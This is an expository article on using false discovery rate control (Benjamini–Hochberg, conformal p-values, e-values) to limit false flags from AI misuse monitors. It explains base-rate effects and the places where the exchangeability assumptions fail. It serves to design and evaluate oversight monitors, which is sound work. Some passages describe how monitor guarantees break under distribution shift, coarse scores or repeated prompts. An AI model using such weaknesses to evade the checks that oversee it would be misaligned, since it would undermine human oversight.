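# Limits on false flags from AI misuse monitors: what false discovery rate control guarantees and where its assumptions fail

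## What is a false flag, and which rate of false flags matters?

Companies that offer AI models to the public also run classifiers, called misuse monitors, that check people's exchanges with those models for misuse such as help with malware or fraud. Nearly all of these exchanges are harmless, but some harmless ones look suspicious, so monitors flag some of them by mistake. Statisticians have worked on a general form of this problem since the 1990s. Their methods, known as false discovery rate control, can cap the expected share of flags that are wrong. Some versions do so without assuming anything about the shape of the data, provided that past and future cases are comparable. However, people use the phrase "false positives" for several quantities, and a cap on one can do little to limit another.

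### Four outcomes and five rates

A monitor gives each exchange a suspicion score and flags the exchange if the score reaches a threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a version in which a language model rates an AI agent's conduct from 1 to 10, and the operator sets the threshold according to how many false positives the human reviewers can handle.

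A flag here is the monitor's decision to treat an exchange as misuse, not the action that follows, which may be a block, a switch to a weaker model, a human review or a ban. A misuse case is an exchange that breaks the policy the monitor enforces, and a benign case is one that does not. A false flag is a flag on a benign case. An exchange that breaks an overly broad policy is still a misuse case, so a flag on it is not a false flag.

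Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are misuse. It flags 80 of those 100 and 0.1% of the benign exchanges. These figures are hypothetical and chosen for easy arithmetic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign cases | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 998,920 | 1,000,000 |

All the usual error rates come from dividing one cell of this table by a total.

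| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (FPR) | false flags ÷ all benign cases | 0.1% |
| Miss rate | missed misuse cases ÷ all misuse cases | 20% |
| False-flag share | false flags ÷ all flags | 93% |
| Precision | correct flags ÷ all flags | 7% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | expected value of the false-flag share | about 93%, if batches like this one are typical |

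A user with no bad intentions cares about the false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who has a thousand harmless exchanges should expect about one false flag if those exchanges are typical, though a toxicologist's may not be. Once flagged, a user who protests their innocence wants to know what share of flags are wrong, which in this batch is 93%.

For the reviewer, the same 93% is wasted work. Reviewing the batch at five minutes a flag takes 90 hours, about 83 of them on harmless exchanges. Someone worried about harm looks instead at the 20 misuse cases the monitor missed, which neither the false-flag share nor the false-positive rate measures.

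The FDR is an average over many batches rather than a property of any single batch. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced it for scientists who test many hypotheses at once. The paper defines the FDR as the expected share of rejected hypotheses that were wrongly rejected, counting the share as zero when there are no rejections. When a monitor flags an exchange, it rejects the hypothesis that the exchange is benign.

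The FDR is defined as an average because nobody can control the false-flag share itself. If a batch contains no misuse, a single flag makes that share 100%, and no rule that ever flags anything can prevent this. A rule can make flags on such batches rare, which keeps the average down. When every case is benign, the FDR is the probability of raising any flag.

One of their examples, a laboratory that screens many chemicals for possible drugs, is close to the reviewer's situation. The laboratory wants plenty of candidates, but too many false leads will overwhelm its follow-up tests. It can tolerate some errors as long as they stay a modest fraction of the candidates it has to follow up.

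### Why rare misuse makes most flags wrong

A monitor that wrongly flags one benign case in a thousand sounds accurate, and by one measure it is: it classifies 99.9% of the million exchanges correctly. Most of its flags are wrong anyway, because benign cases outnumber misuse cases by about 10,000 to one. The relation is easiest to see as a ratio:

false flags per correct flag = (benign cases ÷ misuse cases) × FPR ÷ (1 − miss rate)

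In the example, that gives 9,999 × 0.001 ÷ 0.8, or about 12.5 false flags for each correct one. Better detection hardly helps, because 91% of the flags would still be wrong even if the monitor caught all 100 misuse cases. To bring the false-flag share down to 10% while catching 80 misuse cases, the monitor would have to raise no more than about nine false flags in the whole batch, a false-positive rate of roughly one in 112,000.

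In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

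Axelsson then assumed a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that flagged all 20 of those records would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. He expected a security officer to learn to ignore such alarms altogether, which would make the detector useless however many intrusions it caught. His intrusion figures were also assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot.

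How large can be read off by keeping the monitor fixed, at an 80% catch rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and varying only the prevalence of misuse:

| Misuse cases per million | Correct flags | False flags | False-flag share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 999 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 990 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 900 | 1% |
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 500 | 0.1% |

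The bottom row shows the mix in a typical benchmark. For example, *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests monitors that look for misbehaviour by AI models, has 3,010 samples, exactly half of them misbehaviour. On that mix, one in 800 of the flags raised by the monitor in the example would be wrong. Yang and colleagues sensibly report the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately, since neither depends on the mix. Across 22 language models used as monitors, they found that a low miss rate tended to come with a high false-positive rate, and vice versa.

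Pramod and colleagues avoid F1, a popular score that combines precision with the catch rate, for the same reason. F1 changes with the prevalence of misuse, which is far higher in benchmarks than in the real world. They instead report the catch rate at a false-positive rate below 10%. That is a loose limit for live traffic, since a 10% rate would mean about 100,000 false flags over the million exchanges in the example.

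A benchmark can still be useful to an operator who recalculates precision for a realistic prevalence. *HALLMARK* (2026) does this for language models that check reference lists for invented citations. If 2% of citations are bad, GPT-5.1's precision is 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flags are false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer bad citations, but its precision is 9.3% because it flags far fewer good ones. The tool with the higher ratio of catch rate to false-positive rate has the better precision at any prevalence.

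*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, computes precision from the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals. Otherwise, a service that raises no false flags on the test set would have an estimated precision of 100% at every prevalence. That estimate would be unreliable, because zero false flags on 300 benign cases is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 false flags on the benign traffic in the example.

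The prevalence of misuse is hard to estimate. A company cannot calculate it from its flags alone, because some flags are false and some misuse goes unflagged. It could label a random sample of traffic, but if one exchange in 10,000 is misuse, a sample of 10,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. Any statement about the false-flag share that relies on a guessed prevalence is only as reliable as the guess. This is a large part of the appeal of methods that limit the share without knowing the prevalence.

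### Comparing new cases with old ones

Those methods start from a calibration set, a group of cases with known labels that were kept out of the monitor's training. The operator compares the scores of new cases with theirs. Similarly, a landlord installing a smoke alarm might cook a hundred ordinary dinners beneath it and write down the readings. None of the dinners involves a fire, so the readings show what the alarm registers when nothing is wrong, and a later reading above all hundred deserves attention. A misuse monitor's equivalent of these dinners is a set of exchanges that someone has confirmed to be benign.

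The comparison is fair only if the new benign cases are exchangeable with the old ones. Cases are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged, or, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) puts it informally, if they are "equally likely to appear in any order". Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, so the tenth card is as likely to be an ace as the first. They are not independent, because an ace dealt early leaves fewer for later. Daily temperatures from January to June are not exchangeable, because they follow a seasonal trend that shuffling would destroy.

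For a monitor, exchangeability means that today's benign exchanges could be swapped with those in the calibration set without anyone being able to tell. A company can break this condition through its choice of calibration data, even before any user changes their behaviour. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of phishing filters, points out that emails confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample of legitimate email. The filter cleared some of them automatically, and analysts had a reason to look at others. A calibration set made up of old false flags would have unusually high scores, while one made up of automatically cleared traffic would have unusually low scores.

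If the condition holds and there are no tied scores, a new benign case ranked with 99 benign calibration cases is equally likely to take any place. It therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest, however the scores are distributed. Similarly, if 100 strangers queue in random order, the last has a 1 in 100 chance of being the tallest, whether they are jockeys, basketball players or a mixture.

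A guarantee of this sort is distribution-free, meaning that it is valid whatever distribution the data come from, as long as the exchangeability assumption holds. Using it therefore doesn't require knowing how the scores are distributed.

### Why a tuned threshold carries no guarantee

An operator can limit false flags by collecting benign test cases and deploying the lowest threshold at which the monitor flags no more than 0.1% of them. The monitor may still flag more than 0.1% of benign cases overall, because the rate was measured on one sample and the operator picked the lowest threshold that happened to pass.

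Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this with 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 points each. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold whose measured false-positive rate was at most 5%. Because they had generated the data, they could also compute each threshold's true false-positive rate, which was at most 5% for only about half of the thresholds. Cross-validation, which averages the measurement over several splits of the data, did no better. The data distribution did not change, so the excess false positives were due entirely to chance in sampling.

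Chance has a larger effect at the low rates that monitors need. With 10,000 benign test cases and a target of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the ten or so highest scores. If the scores have no ties, the true rate will exceed the target nearly 60% of the time, and the middle 90% of outcomes run from about 0.06% to 0.17%. In the running example, that range is about 600 to 1,700 false flags, even though the threshold flagged exactly 0.1% of the test set.

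A threshold can also miss its target false-positive rate on new data. Bista and colleagues tuned thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on one part of an email collection and measured the rate on another part. It was 0.8% for BERT, a small language model they had trained for the task, 1.5% for GPT-4o and 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,705 legitimate emails in the tuning set, sampling luck cannot plausibly explain the 4.0%. Bista and colleagues attribute the difference to coarse scores, because Claude returned only 11 distinct values while BERT returned 1,176. When hundreds of emails share a score, a threshold must flag all of them or none.

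The test cases may also not have been comparable with the traffic in the first place. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that read a language model's internal signals for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on benign prompts from real users. For one detector, the actual rate was between about 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. Collecting more curated prompts would not have fixed this failure of exchangeability.

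Sampling luck, by contrast, is easy to correct for. The operator makes the threshold slightly stricter than the measured rate alone would require, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact correction. With 10,000 calibration cases and a 0.1% target, the operator may let the monitor flag at most nine cases, rather than ten. A new exchangeable benign case then has at most a 0.1% chance of being flagged, averaged over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Tong and colleagues offer a stricter rule for an operator who wants to be, say, 95% sure that the threshold actually in use meets the target.

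Both corrections limit the false-positive rate, but the monitor in the running example already has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 93% of its flags are still wrong. To limit the share of flags that are false, we need a rule that adjusts to the whole batch of scores, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applied to conformal p-values. A conformal p-value is a new case's rank among the calibration scores, converted to a number between 0 and 1.

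## How can past cases put a limit on the share of false flags?

Suppose an operator has run the monitor on n benign calibration cases and kept the scores. When a new case arrives, the operator counts how many of them look at least as suspicious and computes

p = (1 + number of benign calibration scores at least as high as the new score) ÷ (n + 1)

A new case's conformal p-value is the share of cases, counting the calibration cases and the new case itself, that score at least as high as the new case. With 99 calibration cases, a new case that outscores all of them gets 1/100, or 0.01. If six of them score at least as high, the new case gets 0.07, and if all 99 do, it gets 1.

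The 1 in the numerator stands for the new case itself. When no scores are tied, an exchangeable benign case is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the probability that its p-value is 0.07 or lower is exactly 7%. More generally, the probability that a benign case has a p-value of at most t is no more than t, which is the defining property of a p-value. Leaving out the 1 would break this property, because a new case that outscored the whole calibration set would get a p-value of 0, even though a benign case can score that high. Ties do not break it, because the formula counts a tied calibration case as higher, which can only raise the p-value.

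None of this depends on the monitor's accuracy. A monitor that assigned scores at random would still have valid p-values, but they would be no lower for misuse than for harmless exchanges. The operator does need to keep the calibration cases out of the monitor's training data. A monitor trained on them as examples of harmless use would tend to give them low scores, which would make new harmless cases look suspicious by comparison.

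### From p-values to flags

A fixed limit on each p-value would cap only the false-positive rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) instead derives the threshold from the whole batch. For m new cases and a cap of α on the FDR, it has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Give the k-th lowest p-value a limit of α × k ÷ m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and flag the k cases with the lowest p-values. If no p-value is within its limit, flag nothing.

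Take ten new cases, 99 benign calibration cases and a cap of 20%. The limits then rise in steps of 0.02.

| k | Calibration cases scoring at least as high | p-value | BH limit | Estimated false-flag share if flagging stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 17% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 30% |
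| 6 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 52% |
| 7 | 41 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 8 | 57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 73% |
| 9 | 75 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 84% |
| 10 | 92 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 93% |

BH flags the first four cases. The fifth p-value is above its limit, and so are all the later ones.

The rule can also be read as a limit on the estimated share of false flags, shown in the last column. If the operator flags everything with a p-value of 0.07 or lower, each benign case has a 7% chance of a flag, so ten new cases should produce at most 0.7 false flags on average. Four cases have p-values that low, so the estimated share is 0.7 ÷ 4, or 17.5%. Flagging the fifth case too would raise it to 1.5 ÷ 5, or 30%. Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, describe the same rule as a screening process that starts with the whole batch and drops the least suspicious cases one at a time until the estimate is within the cap. The estimate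 tends to be too high because it treats all ten new cases as benign.

BH uses the largest k that passes, even if a smaller one fails. If the third p-value had been 0.07 instead of 0.05, it would have exceeded its limit of 0.06. BH would have flagged that case anyway, because the fourth p-value would still have been within its limit of 0.08.

The threshold also depends on the rest of the batch. BH flags the case with a p-value of 0.07 only because three others look more suspicious. If those three had scored low, BH would have flagged nothing. The older Bonferroni correction gives every case the same limit, α ÷ m, which is 0.02 here, and would have flagged two cases. It limits the chance of any false flag in the batch to 20%, which is stricter than capping the FDR at 20%.

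The operator has to choose the cap before seeing the results. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) point out in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that raising it from 5% to 10% because 5% produced too few flags invalidates the guarantee. The operator must also fix the model, the score and the data split beforehand. A large batch usually requires a large calibration set, since with n calibration cases no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1).

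### Why the cap holds

If m₀ of the m new cases are benign, BH keeps the FDR at or below α × m₀ ÷ m. With seven benign cases among the ten, this limit is 14%. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, showed that the FDR of BH with conformal p-values equals this limit whenever α(n + 1)/m is a whole number and there are no ties. In the example, α(n + 1)/m is 2, so the FDR is exactly 14%, regardless of the monitor or what the misuse looks like.

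The limit on the average share of false flags holds even for a monitor that assigns scores at random. Such a monitor would flag something in only 20% of batches, and in those batches an average of 70% of the flags would be wrong. Batches with no flags count as zero, so the average across all batches is 14%. A good monitor has the same average, but it flags something in nearly every batch, and most of its flags are correct.

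The rule also works on a large scale. Mary and Roquain apply it to a search for galaxies in the early Universe, with about 3.3 million candidate bright spots and a similar number of calibration readings, which come from dark spots in the same data with the sign reversed.

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives short proofs of the cap by splitting the FDR into contributions from individual benign cases. If R is the number of flags, each false flag adds 1/R to the false-flag share. The cap therefore holds if each benign case adds no more than α/m on average.

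Suppose R were always 4. BH would then flag a benign case if its p-value was 0.08 or lower, which has a probability of at most 8%. The flag would add 1/4 to the share of false flags, so the case would contribute at most 2% on average. If R were always 5, the case would have at most a 10% chance of being flagged, and the flag would add 1/5, so the average contribution would again be at most 2%. A looser limit makes a false flag more likely, but each false flag adds less to the share, and the two effects cancel because BH's limits grow in proportion to k. Ten benign cases would therefore contribute at most 20% in total, which is the cap.

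R actually varies, and it depends partly on the p-value of the case being tested. One of Wang's proofs handles this by recalculating the number of flags with that p-value set to zero. If BH flags the case at its actual p-value, the recalculated number equals R. The recalculated number depends only on the other cases, so if the p-values are independent, the argument for a fixed R applies to each value the number can take.

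### Why one calibration set can serve the whole batch

Conformal p-values are not independent, because every new case is compared with the same calibration set. If the 99 calibration scores happen to be unusually low, all the new cases look more suspicious than they should, and their p-values are all too low. Bates, Candès and colleagues calculated in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2022) that, with n calibration cases, the p-values of two benign cases have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.01 when n is 99.

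Even a correlation this small can cause extra false alarms when there are many pairs of cases. Fisher's combination test sums the logarithms of the p-values to check whether a batch contains any misuse. Bates and colleagues considered a version that should raise a false alarm on 5% of entirely benign batches. With three times as many new cases as calibration cases, and large numbers of both, the false alarm rate is 20.5%.

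Some kinds of dependence between cases can also weaken BH's guarantee. Wang shows that in the worst case the bound on the FDR grows by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of cases. The factor is 2.9 for ten cases, which would turn a 20% cap into 59%, and 14.4 for a million. An operator could compensate by lowering α, or use e-BH, a version of BH for e-values that needs no assumption about dependence.

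Neither is necessary for conformal p-values, because Bates and colleagues proved that these p-values have a specific kind of positive dependence, called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, learning that one benign case has a higher p-value never makes high p-values less likely for the other cases.

To see why, we can pool the 99 calibration cases with one benign new case. If the new case has a p-value of 0.07, it has the seventh-highest score in the pool of 100, and the other 99 scores are the calibration set. If its p-value had been 0.08 in the same pool, it would have had the eighth-highest score, and the only change to the calibration set would have been that it contained the seventh-highest score instead of the eighth. The other new cases would then have been compared with a slightly higher set of scores, so their p-values could only have stayed the same or risen.

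Under positive dependence, a low p-value tends to come with other low p-values, and therefore with more flags. This helps BH because a false flag raises the false-flag share most when there are few other flags. BH would be at more risk if a benign case's p-value tended to be low when the others were high.

The formal argument, which Wang also gives, is short. Write L(r) = αr/m for the limit that applies when there are r flags. On average, a benign case with p-value p contributes the sum, over r from 1 to m, of

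(1/r) × P(p ≤ L(r)) × P(R = r | p ≤ L(r))

The first two factors multiply to at most α/m, so it remains to show that the last factors add up to no more than 1. Positive dependence implies that relaxing the condition from p ≤ L(r) to p ≤ L(r + 1) cannot make a large number of flags more likely. It follows that

P(R = r | p ≤ L(r)) ≤ P(R ≥ r | p ≤ L(r)) − P(R ≥ r + 1 | p ≤ L(r + 1))

In the sum over r, each line's subtracted term cancels the first term of the next line. This leaves only P(R ≥ 1 | p ≤ L(1)), which equals 1 because BH always flags a case with a p-value of α/m or lower.

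Bates and colleagues assumed that benign cases are independent of one another and that scores have no ties. Language-model monitors can violate both assumptions, the second by giving coarse scores, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the phishing study. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) proves that positive dependence, and therefore the BH cap, still holds if the operator breaks ties at random. This makes the flags somewhat arbitrary, since BH may flag only one of two exchanges with the same score.

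*Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) shows that the guarantee holds without independence if the benign cases, old and new, are exchangeable given the misuse cases, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. This allows for a disturbance that moves every score by the same amount, because the ranks stay the same. It does not cover a user who sends nearly the same harmless prompt 50 times, because those 50 cases resemble each other more than they resemble the calibration cases. Counting each user only once, in both the calibration set and the new batch, would reduce this problem.

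*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) reports that Goeman has constructed a procedure that is uniformly better than BH under positive dependence. An older refinement, Storey's correction, estimates the benign share m₀ ÷ m from the number of high p-values and relaxes the cap accordingly. Bates and colleagues proved that it remains valid for conformal p-values. If one case in 10,000 is misuse, however, the benign share is so close to 1 that Storey's correction makes almost no difference.

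### Comparing new cases with benign cases only

The calibration set has so far contained only benign cases. Bates and colleagues call testing new cases against such a set outlier detection. The hypothesis about each new case is that it comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases. In one of their examples, which is close to misuse monitoring, an automated system marks financial transactions as possibly fraudulent, and someone then has to review them and perhaps contact the customer.

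In this outlier set-up, only the benign cases have to be comparable with past cases. Misuse can take any form, including new ones. Its frequency can also change from batch to batch, because the cap holds for any given mix of benign and misuse cases. The operator needs no labelled examples of misuse, which are hard to collect when misuse is rare. If a few misuse cases slip into the calibration set, their high scores typically raise the p-values of new cases. BH then catches less misuse, but the cap on false flags still holds.

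However, the p-value measures whether a case resembles earlier benign cases, not whether it breaks the policy. Suppose thousands of people start using a model for a harmless purpose that did not exist when the operator collected the calibration set. If the monitor gives these exchanges high scores, BH may flag many of them, and the cap no longer applies. Weighted p-values can correct for some such changes, and *Almost Controlled* (2026) studies the FDR of BH with these weighted p-values.

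### Using labels from the whole traffic

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) starts from a different problem, choosing promising candidates from a large pool. A drug company, for example, might want to pick molecules worth testing in the laboratory. Here the calibration cases are a sample from the whole pool, good and bad, and each pairs a candidate's features with its known outcome. For new candidates, the company has only the features, and it wants to select those whose outcome would exceed some threshold.

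For a misuse monitor, the outcome could be a plain label or a grade. Suppose reviewers grade the severity of misuse from 0 to 10, and the operator wants to flag exchanges that reviewers would grade above 5. The monitor predicts a severity of 8 for a new exchange. A flag on it would be false if the reviewer's grade were 5 or lower, which is at least 3 points below the prediction. The operator therefore counts the calibration cases in which the reviewer's grade was more than 3 points below the monitor's prediction, adds 1, and divides by n + 1. The result is a p-value, and BH works as before.

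The selection set-up assumes that case-label pairs are exchangeable between the calibration sample and the new batch, whose labels nobody has seen. Misuse in the new traffic must therefore be about as common as in the sample, and of the same kinds. This is a much stronger assumption than the outlier set-up makes.

The p-values also have a slightly different meaning, because whether a new case is benign is now a matter of chance. Jin and Candès show that the probability that a case is both benign and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. Among benign cases, low p-values can be more common than that. In one of their examples, more than 9% of benign cases have p-values of 0.05 or lower. The FDR cap still holds, because a case must both be benign and have a low p-value to be a false flag.

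One of Jin and Candès's experiments shows that selecting cases by confidence in individual predictions can leave a large share of false selections. Only 3% of the molecules in the experiment are active against an HIV target. Conformal prediction, a related technique, gives each molecule a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Jin and Candès selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". When the chosen probability was 90%, about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive, and even at 99%, more than 35% were. The sets contained the true label as often as promised, largely because most of them listed both labels. Applying BH to the p-values kept the FDR close to its target and found many more active molecules than the Bonferroni correction.

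With yes-or-no labels and a suitable score, the two set-ups differ only in the denominator of the p-value. Suppose the calibration sample has 899 benign and 100 misuse cases, and eight of the benign ones score at least as high as a new case. The selection set-up divides by the number of calibration cases plus one, which gives 9/1,000, or 0.009. Jin and Candès also describe a label-conditional variant that leaves out the misuse cases, which gives 9/900, or 0.010. This variant has the same p-values as the outlier set-up, and its cap also holds for any given labels in the new batch. The main version has lower p-values, so it flags everything the variant flags and sometimes more.

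The label-conditional variant seems the better choice for misuse monitors. If one case in 10,000 is misuse, dividing by all the calibration cases lowers the p-values by only about 0.01%. But because misuse is so rare, an operator might add known examples until they make up half of the calibration set, as in many benchmarks. Dividing by all the cases would then halve every p-value, and a nominal 20% cap would allow an FDR of about 40%. The label-conditional variant gives the same p-values however many misuse cases the operator adds.

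An operator can sometimes make cases exchangeable instead of assuming that they are. Jin and Candès extend their result to random samples from a fixed pool, such as a drug library when a company has tested a random part of it. An AI company could similarly collect a day's traffic, have reviewers label a random sample, and run BH on the rest. The random draw would make the labeled and unlabeled cases exchangeable even if users had behaved unusually that day. However, the company couldn't flag anything until the reviewers had finished, so it couldn't use this method to block an exchange as it happens.

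### Separate caps for groups, and scores learned from the batch

A cap on the whole batch can hide large differences between groups of people. Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021) show this in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved*, using data on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. They set a classifier so that 25% of the people it marked as future reoffenders would not reoffend. The share was close to 25% overall, but not within individual racial groups. A misuse monitor could have the same problem with, for example, users who write in different languages.

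Their method uses the scores directly to compute an R-value for each new case, which is roughly the lowest cap at which the operator would flag that case. The operator then flags every case whose R-value is at or below the chosen cap. If the ten cases in the worked example belong to one group, their R-values are the percentages in the last column, so the fifth case would need a cap of at least 30%. To protect several groups, the operator compares each new case only with calibration and new cases from the same group.

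To compute the R-value, Rava and colleagues use the number of benign calibration cases above a threshold to estimate how many of the cases flagged at that threshold are benign, which the operator cannot see. They assume that features, group and label are jointly exchangeable, and prove that the FDR in each group is at most γα, where γ is the expected ratio of the benign share of the new cases to that of the calibration cases. This ratio is usually close to 1. A conservative version divides by the number of benign calibration cases only, which removes the factor γ. It amounts to running BH on label-conditional p-values within each group. Both versions need enough calibration cases from every group, which may be hard to get for small groups.

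These methods use a fixed monitor score, which may miss kinds of misuse that appear after the score was set. AdaDetect, by Marandon and colleagues, instead learns the score from the batch itself. It splits the known benign cases into two parts, mixes the second part with the new, unlabelled cases, and trains a classifier to tell the first part from the mix. Because misuse occurs only in the mix, the classifier can use anything that distinguishes misuse from ordinary traffic, and misuse cases tend to get high scores. The second benign part then serves as the calibration set for the p-values, and BH chooses the flags. In one demonstration, AdaDetect searches for handwritten 9s in a mixture of 4s and 9s when its only labelled examples are 4s.

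AdaDetect can train on the cases under test because it requires the learned score to stay the same when the calibration and new cases are shuffled together. Otherwise, the classifier could learn to recognise the new batch and give all of it high scores, benign cases included, which would spoil the comparison. Under this requirement, the training uses no information about which cases are for calibration and which are new, so any overfitting affects the benign cases of both types alike and their scores remain exchangeable. Marandon and colleagues prove that the p-values are still positively dependent and that the FDR stays within α × m₀ ÷ m, even if the classifier performs poorly.

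A poor classifier would still catch little misuse, and a classifier has few examples to learn from when misuse is rare. If 100 exchanges in a million are misuse, an operator might do better with a score trained on labelled misuse from earlier months.

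## What do e-values add to p-values?

With conformal p-values, BH's cap on the false discovery rate relies on their positive dependence and on the operator choosing the cap before seeing any results. E-values, another measure of evidence, can remove both requirements, but monitors that use them often catch less misuse.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the case is benign. It can be read as the payout, in dollars, of a $1 bet against the claim that the case is benign, settled once the monitor has scored the case. If the claim is true, the bet pays at most $1 on average, so a payout of $20 is evidence against the claim. A benign case could still produce a payout of $20 or more by luck, but the chance is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average payout would exceed $1.

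*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) uses financial traders as an example. If a trader has no skill, and so no expected profit in any month regardless of earlier results, $1 invested with that trader will be worth at most $1 on average after any number of months. The investment's actual value in dollars is an e-value for the hypothesis that the trader has no skill. A p-value would be hard to calculate because it requires knowing how likely each outcome is, and the monthly returns may depend on one another in complicated ways.

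E-values are also easy to combine. The average of several e-values for the same case is always an e-value. The product of two e-values is also an e-value if the second averages at most 1 regardless of the first's value, which makes e-values useful for streams of traffic.

An e-value of E converts to a p-value of 1/E, so an e-value of 20 becomes a p-value of 0.05. Converting a p-value to an e-value loses more evidence. One standard formula, 1/√p − 1, turns a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value of only about 3.5.

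### Flagging with e-values

Wang and Ramdas's procedure, e-BH, works like BH. For m new cases and a cap of α, the operator finds the largest k for which the k-th highest e-value is at least m/(αk), and flags the k cases with the highest e-values. With ten cases and a cap of 20%, flagging one case requires an e-value of at least 50, flagging two requires two e-values of at least 25, and flagging four requires four of at least 12.5.

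This is the same as running BH on the p-values 1/E. However, the cap now holds however the cases depend on one another, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let R be the number of flags. Every flagged case has an e-value E of at least m/(αR), which can be rearranged as

1/R ≤ αE/m

Each false flag adds 1/R to the false-flag share, so it adds at most αE/m. Benign cases without a flag add nothing. Therefore

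false-flag share ≤ (α/m) × (sum of the e-values of all benign cases)

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if the terms are dependent. Each of the m₀ benign cases has an average e-value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α × m₀ ÷ m under any dependence. BH has the same limit under positive dependence, but its worst-case limit is 14.4 times higher for a million cases.

*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the proof still works if the benign cases' e-values add up to at most m on average, even if some of them average more than 1. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) cites the result that, under this looser definition, every method that controls the FDR is a form of e-BH. Given any method with an FDR of at most α, we can assign m/(αR) to each case it flags and 0 to every other case. The benign cases'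 values then add up to m/α times the share of flags that are false. That share averages at most α, so the sum averages at most m, and e-BH flags exactly the same cases as the method.

### Turning monitor scores into e-values

Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, describe e-values that an operator can calculate from a calibration set. The operator first finds a cut-off, which is the lowest score, among all calibration and new cases, at which the estimated false-flag share is still within the cap. New cases below the cut-off get an e-value of 0. Those at or above it get

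(n + 1) ÷ (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the cut-off)

For a fixed cut-off, a benign case's e-value averages 1. Suppose we pool 99 calibration cases with one new benign case, and eight of the 100 reach the cut-off. The new case has an 8% chance of being one of the eight. If it is, its e-value is 100 ÷ 8, or 12.5, and otherwise it is 0, so the average is 8% × 12.5, or 1. The actual cut-off varies with the batch, but Lee and colleagues prove that the average is still at most 1.

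In the earlier example, with ten new cases and a cap of 20%, six calibration cases scored at least as high as the fourth new case. The cut-off can go slightly lower, to the seventh calibration score, where the estimate is 0.8 false flags among four, or exactly 20%. The top four cases each get an e-value of 12.5, which is just enough for four flags. (Putting the cut-off at the fourth case's own score would give about 14.3, but benign cases would then average more than 1.)

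So e-BH flags the same four cases as BH. The results must match because "the estimated share is at most α" and "the e-value is at least m/(αk)" are the same inequality rearranged. In this basic setting, e-values give the operator no advantage over p-values.

Converting the conformal p-values to e-values with the standard formula would be worse. The four cases would get e-values of 9.0, 6.1, 3.5 and 2.8, and e-BH would flag none of them. *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values* (Bashari, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) found that such conversions detected almost nothing in simulations with 1,000 calibration cases.

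### Flagging the same cases every time

Bashari and colleagues wanted to remove a source of randomness from these methods. An operator who trains a monitor on some of the known benign cases and calibrates it on the rest usually divides them at random. A different division can produce different flags on the same traffic, which would be hard to explain to a flagged user. An operator could also try several divisions and keep the most convenient result.

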